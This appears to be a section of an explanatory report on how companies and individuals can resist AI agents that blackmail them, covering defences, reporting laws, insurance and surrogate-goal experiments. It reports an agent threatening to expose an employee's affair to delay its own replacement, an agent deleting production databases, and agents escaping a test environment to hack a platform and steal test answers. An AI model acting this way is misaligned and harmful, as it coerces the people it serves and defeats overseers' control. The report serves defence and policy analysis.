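Operators and users can make themselves harder to coerce by changing the values in the payment condition, R + K < (p1 − p0) × L, before any agent threatens them. Training models not to blackmail people should make threats rarer, but it doesn't help someone who has already received one.

Nobody appears to have tested these defences on people facing a threat from an AI. Evidence from human extortion supports some of them, and the rest rely on reasoning.

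| What changes | Defence | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Less to lose (lower L) | Systems that the company can restore | Fairly strong analogy with ransomware |
| Less to lose (lower L) | Less private data within the agent's reach | Reasoning, plus a weak analogy with data theft |
| Less to lose (lower L) | Narrow permissions | Reasoning alone |
| A weaker threat (lower p1) | Someone else can cut off the agent | Reasoning alone |
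| Costlier compliance (higher K) | Two-person approval | Reasoning alone |
| Costlier compliance (higher K) | Limits on what one person can pay or grant | Weak analogy with Italy's asset freeze |
| Costlier compliance (higher K) | A rule that concessions made under threat are void | Weak analogy with no-concessions policies |
| Less isolation | A confidential way to report threats | Weak analogy with sextortion |

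### Leaving the agent less to threaten

In the Dutch ransomware cases, victims whose backups worked were much less likely to pay. Backups should help just as much against an agent that threatens to corrupt a company's records, as long as the agent can't reach them. An agent with an administrator's login might be able to delete both the records and the backups.

Agents can do this kind of damage. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) reports that a coding agent deleted PocketOS Software's live production databases in April 2026. This was an accident, not extortion, but a company that can recover from such an accident can also recover if an agent deletes its databases after a refused demand.

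The best protection against a threat to reveal a secret is to keep the secret from the agent, since backups don't help. In the 2025 blackmail test, the agent learned about Kyle's affair because it could read the company's email archive. An agent that answers current email may need only the last few weeks of messages, although this limit will make it less useful when someone asks about an old conversation. The law firm Jones Day is a weak analogy, since its stolen files were old and it apparently did not pay.

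Narrow permissions can separate a secret from the means of revealing it. An agent that reads private messages but can send email only to colleagues can't write to a manager's wife. A company could also have one agent read private mail and another write to outsiders, but that would fail if the first agent could pass the secret to the second.

Lowering L does more for a company than for an employee whose own secret is at stake. Suppose the finance manager from the previous section would pay $50,000 to keep his affair secret. He thinks exposure is 50% likely if he refuses to delay the agent's replacement and 40% likely if he agrees. Agreeing is therefore worth $5,000 to him, and the company pays for the delay. If the agent had found only milder material, so that exposure would cost him $10,000, agreeing would still be worth $1,000 to him and cost him nothing, so he would probably give in either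 way.

### Letting someone else cut off the agent

The finance manager's decision changes if a colleague can disconnect the agent quickly. Suppose this cuts the chance of exposure after a refusal from 50% to 10%. If he gives in, the agent stays connected and the chance of exposure is 40%, so his expected loss is now $15,000 higher than if he refuses.

Someone other than the person under threat should hold this power. An agent can tell a manager that it will send the messages as soon as he touches its settings, and he may be too frightened to test the threat. The agent can't watch everyone in the IT department as easily, and they have no secret at stake.

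A company could let any employee ask for an agent's suspension without giving a reason. The manager could then get help without mentioning the affair. Some requests would be false alarms. If each one wasted $300 of work and staff raised 20 a year, the company would lose $6,000 a year, which seems cheap for a way to stop an agent with access to its accounts.

This works only if suspension is fast and complete. Only about a quarter of the security executives in Okta's survey could do it within minutes, and an agent can send an email in seconds. A company could give itself more time by holding an agent's messages to unfamiliar recipients for an hour, during which someone could delete them. The hold would also delay urgent messages to new customers, and it wouldn't stop an agent that had prepared a second email account.

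Home users are worse off because they usually have no IT department to ask. They could give a friend or relative the power to suspend the agent, but few people are likely to arrange this in advance. The next best option is to contact the company that runs the model, provided it answers quickly.

### Making it harder to give in

Companies often require two people to approve a large payment. An AI agent may demand something other than money, so the same rule should cover postponing an agent's replacement and widening its permissions. Otherwise a frightened manager acting alone could grant the demands an agent is most likely to make.

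A second approver adds to K, the other costs of complying. Suppose the finance manager thinks there is a 20% chance that his colleague will discover what he is doing, and that discovery would cost him $50,000. That adds $10,000 to the cost of giving in, which is more than the $5,000 he would gain.

This defence depends on the colleague checking the action before signing. People often approve an agent's overreaching actions when prompted, and a second signature from someone who signs everything adds almost nothing to K.

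Limits on what one person can pay or grant work in a similar way. The nearest analogy, Italy's freeze on the assets of hostages' families, is weak because nobody has shown how much the freeze reduced kidnapping. Some families also got round the freeze, and a manager could likewise get round a limit by splitting one large payment into several small ones or granting a series of one-week delays.

A company could also announce that it will reverse any concession an employee makes under threat once it finds out. The agent then gains less from a threat, because it can expect to keep the concession only while the employee stays silent. Its promise to keep the employee's secret also becomes less credible, since it has less reason to do so once the concession is reversed. An employee who foresees this has less to gain by giving in.

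No-concessions policies may not deter kidnappers who have never heard of them. An operator can avoid this problem by writing the rule into the agent's instructions. The agent may still not believe the rule or take it into account, just as some models in the 2025 tests broke an explicit rule against using private affairs as leverage. Even with the rule, a company can't reverse every concession. It can withdraw permissions it has granted, but it can't easily recover cryptocurrency or unsend a confidential file.

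The main objection to all three measures is that they protect the company but can leave the employee worse off. If the agent carries out its threat anyway, the company can keep to its schedule, but the manager's marriage may suffer. Colombia's Constitutional Court raised a similar objection when it refused to let the state punish families for paying ransoms. A company that adopts these measures should therefore also make it easier for its staff to get help.

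### A safe way to report the threat

Whether the finance manager reports the threat depends mainly on what he expects to happen to him afterwards. Suppose the embarrassment of telling anyone about the affair would be as bad for him as losing $2,000. The agent would then lose its access, cutting the chance of wider exposure to 10%. If the company might also discipline or sideline him, he counts that risk as an expected loss of $30,000.

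| What he does | His expected cost |
|---|---|
| Refuses and tells nobody | $25,000 |
| Gives in | $20,000 |
| Reports it and risks discipline | $37,000 |
| Reports it with a promise of protection | $7,000 |

Protection makes reporting the threat by far the least harmful option for the person being threatened, who would otherwise do best to give in. The company also benefits because it learns that one of its agents is threatening people.

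A manager who reports that an agent is blackmailing him needs specific protection. The person who takes the report should be outside his chain of command and able to suspend the agent without explaining why. The company should promise not to punish him for the secret or for anything he has already conceded, because someone who has already given in may be even more afraid to speak up. Some secrets will be too serious for such a promise. If the agent has discovered that the manager is stealing from the company, the company can hardly agree to overlook it, so he will remain easy to coerce.

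The evidence for promising victims protection comes mostly from sextortion, where fear of judgement keeps many victims from telling anyone. Such a promise should reduce that fear, but no survey has shown that victims who tell someone comply less often as a result.

The evidence is better for giving the agent itself a channel for its concerns, which nearly eliminated blackmail in Gomez's study. That result is about how often models make threats, not how people respond to them, but a company could easily provide both channels.

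### Whether the law would require a report

California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines catastrophic risk to include a model acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be extortion if a human did it, so the law might cover blackmail by an agent.

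Even so, it almost certainly wouldn't apply to a case like Kyle's. Extortion counts only if it could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The developer doesn't have to report it until that harm has happened. Silent Ransom Group's alleged $207 million is about a fifth of the financial threshold, and it came from separate attacks. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a fall in the value of equity, such as a drop in a company's share price, doesn't count towards the threshold.

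Developers must also report an incident in which they lose control of a model and at least one person dies or suffers bodily injury. This might cover a blackmail victim's suicide, but the law doesn't define loss of control, so it is unclear whether an agent that threatens its user would qualify.

Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent could blackmail a customer's finance manager without deceiving the developer, who may never look at the messages.

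SB 53 also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so it leaves out agents that run on smaller models. The requirement that the model act without meaningful human oversight probably excludes cases where criminals direct agents to extort companies, as in the 2025 case involving Claude Code. Ordinary criminal law covers those criminals, but it doesn't require the developer to report them to the state.

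New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state's governor signed the final amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The text published by the New York State Assembly (2026) uses the same definitions, including the one that mentions extortion, but sets a stricter deadline. Once developers have good reason to believe that an incident has occurred, they have 72 hours to report it to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

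A real case shows how narrow these definitions are. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a test. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, doubted that OpenAI had to report this. They pointed out that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, and that three of the four categories require someone to have been harmed. Mission Local reports that a California official told a hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Since a successful attack on another company didn't qualify, a private threat to one employee is very unlikely to.

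Victims can try to report the threat themselves. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal where members of the public can submit reports confidentially. But the report has to explain why the event is a critical safety incident, and most blackmail would not qualify. SB 53 requires Cal OES to review reports from developers but only permits it to review those from the public. The law also exempts reports of critical safety incidents from public-records requests, though it's unclear whether this would protect someone whose report did not qualify.

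California's rules may change. OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53 after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to develop new AI safety plans (LAist, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California needs to make sure developers report enough information about serious incidents.

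Arnold and Llerena want developers to report some events before anyone is harmed, including safety and security failures. For extortion, the most useful change would be to make developers report any credible threat that a model makes outside a test, whatever the size of the demand. An agent that demands a week's delay does little damage, but other people may be using copies of the same model. This rule would still miss threats whose victims tell nobody, because developers can report only what they discover.

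### Help from developers and insurers

A threatened user mainly needs the developer to stop the agent within minutes, keep the matter private and find out whether the secret has already left the system. When a developer releases a new model, both state laws require it to publish a way for people to contact it. Neither requires a quick reply, and a general contact address is unlikely to help someone who has an hour to decide whether to comply.

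After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave the company special access to its models and helped its staff use them to improve their defences, according to Al Jazeera's *How are companies, governments responding to the OpenAI hack?*. This was useful to a company with its own security engineers, but it would not help a person whose family is about to receive his private messages.

Insurers spent much of 2026 reducing their exposure to losses that AI causes. In July, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described them as preparing to exclude AI risks. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that by November exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most customers had not checked whether they were still covered. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes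 over what the new exclusions mean.

*AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) quotes Erin Kenneally as saying that insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it. Kenneally's company aims to help insurers price AI risks, so she has an interest in saying that they currently can't, but her account agrees with the others.

It is also unclear which insurance policy would cover extortion by an agent. In September, the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM described four kinds of AI loss: payment fraud using a deepfake, a data breach, a faulty output that harms someone else, and an outage at an important AI provider. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) reports their warning that such losses may not fit neatly into one category. The four kinds do not include an agent threatening its own operator.

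Cyber insurance may not cover extortion by an AI agent, because an agent that threatens to misuse access its operator gave it hasn't necessarily hacked anything. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) says that agents are raising new questions for insurers that have spent years defining a hack.

Insurance exclusions could make companies more likely to give in. Suppose meeting an agent's demand would cost a company $5,000 and reduce the expected damage to its records by $10,000. An uninsured company gains by complying. If a policy covered 80% of the damage, complying would still cost the company $5,000 but save it only $2,000, so it would do better to refuse. Ransomware policies that cover losses better than ransoms have the same effect, as described earlier, but it should be stronger here because an insurer can't reimburse a company for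 agreeing to a delay or wider access.

This help is mostly for companies. A policy could pay to rebuild a database, but it wouldn't repair the finance manager's marriage.

### Letting an AI agent answer the threat

A frightened person might do better to let an AI agent deal with the extorter, for the same reason that a kidnapped person's family relies on an adviser. An agent doesn't feel shame, and it can keep replying through the night. But it may give in too easily or hold out too long.

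Smith and colleagues ran a similar test in which pairs of AI agents negotiated a meeting time for their users. They told one agent to coerce the other into accepting its own user's preferred slot. It got that slot in 53.5% of runs, compared with 2.7% when they told it to negotiate fairly. Another 44.7% of the coercion runs ended without a deal. That figure may be too high because these runs stopped after eight turns, while the others could run for 12.

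The threats gained the coercing agent surprisingly little on average. The researchers scored its preferred slot as 1, an acceptable one as 0.5, and a costly slot or no deal as 0. Coercion averaged at most 0.54, while accepting a compromise every time would have scored 0.5. The coercing agents gave up a near-certain compromise for roughly even odds of getting their preferred slot or scoring 0, and the users on both sides lost out whenever the talks collapsed.

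The outcome depended heavily on which model was threatened. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the target in most of the failed negotiations. It tended to offer a compromise instead of conceding, and the coercing agent often held out for more. Sonnet's approach is reasonable when the worst outcome is a missed meeting, but it could be disastrous when the other side is holding a hospital's files.

In the separate tests where one agent had to approve another's proposal, threats influenced decisions less than false claims did. An agent that resists threats may therefore still fall for a false kidnapping, in which the threat depends on a lie.

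Models can also be poor judges of which threats matter. While preparing the experiments for *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) found that some models seemed never to give in to threats. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend money on pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. The researchers had to write special instructions to get more sensible behaviour. They used models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones probably do better, but anyone who lets an agent decide how to respond to threats should test it first.

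A safer arrangement lets the agent gather facts, stall and alert a trusted person, but not concede anything. For example, it could check whether a supposed hostage answers the phone. Schelling's work on commitment suggests that extorters also have less reason to threaten an agent if they know it has no authority to give in. The owner gains time and information but still has to decide before any deadline, so some pressure remains.

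### Surrogate goals

Oesterheld and colleagues studied surrogate goals as a way to make threats against an AI agent less harmful when the agent refuses. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that a person gives an agent so that others will threaten something harmless instead of something the person cares about.

In one example, Bob lets an AI agent make some of his business decisions. Alice wants Bob out of the local market and threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking his business unless he leaves. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out the threat, she loses $100 and Bob loses customers.

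Now suppose Bob has made his agent care just as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money. Alice can threaten to do that instead. It costs her the same amount, and the agent is just as likely to give in. But if the agent refuses and Alice burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

Alice has no particular reason to switch to the new threat, since both work equally well. Bob could give her a reason by making the agent slightly less willing to yield to threats of hostile adverts. The researchers didn't test this version, because it changes how the agent responds to someone who has never heard of the surrogate goal. In either version, Alice must also believe that the agent really cares about burned money. If she suspects it is pretending, she'll go back to threatening hostile adverts.

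The experiments tested whether a language model could respond to both kinds of threat in the same way. The researchers tried four methods:

- A prompt explained the surrogate goal and asked the model to adopt it.
- Fine-tuning, a form of further training, taught the model to answer threats to burn money as it would have answered ordinary threats.
- A three-step procedure used separate prompts to detect a threat to burn money, translate it into an ordinary threat, and respond to the translation.
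- A version of the three-step procedure used a model fine-tuned to do the translation.

The three-step procedure uses separate prompts, and the one for the final decision contains only the ordinary threat. This matters because a model might refuse more often if it were told that nobody will get hurt.

The researchers tested these methods on 101 scenarios, which GPT-4 wrote and they corrected. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory or it will spread damaging rumours about him. In the alternative version, the company threatens to burn the amount of money that spreading the rumours would have cost. The researchers ran each scenario 20 times to estimate how often a model gave in.

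Fine-tuning made the responses to the two kinds of threat most similar, followed closely by the three-step procedure, while the simple prompt did much worse. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, an old model. It also refused so many of the translations that they could use only 55 of the 101 scenarios for its three-step results. The ranking of the two best methods is therefore less certain than their lead over the simple prompt.

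A surrogate goal could also cause trouble when nobody is making a threat. For instance, an agent might waste its owner's money trying to stop an artist from burning banknotes. The researchers tested for this in 1,216 other scenarios. The three-step procedure changed the models' decisions by at most 1% to 5%, depending on the model, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning. The simple prompt changed them by just over 5% when the model reasoned in writing first and by more than 10% when it didn't. The three-step procedure is therefore the best choice overall.

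Surrogate goals reduce the harm done when extorters carry out their threats, but they don't reduce compliance. An agent with a surrogate goal is designed to give in exactly as often as before. Suppose it faces 100 threats and gives in to 40, and the extorters carry out 30 of the 60 threats it refuses, at a cost to Bob of $1,000 each. If every extorter threatened to burn money instead, Bob would save $30,000. But the agent would still give in 40 times, and extorters would have as much reason as before to threaten him.

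The idea also works badly against some kinds of extortion. It works when the extorter only loses by carrying out the threat, as with Alice's adverts. A data thief may lose almost nothing by publishing a file, so he has little reason to burn money instead. The idea also protects people only when an AI agent decides for them, because the finance manager can't make himself care as much about a stranger burning money as about his wife finding out.
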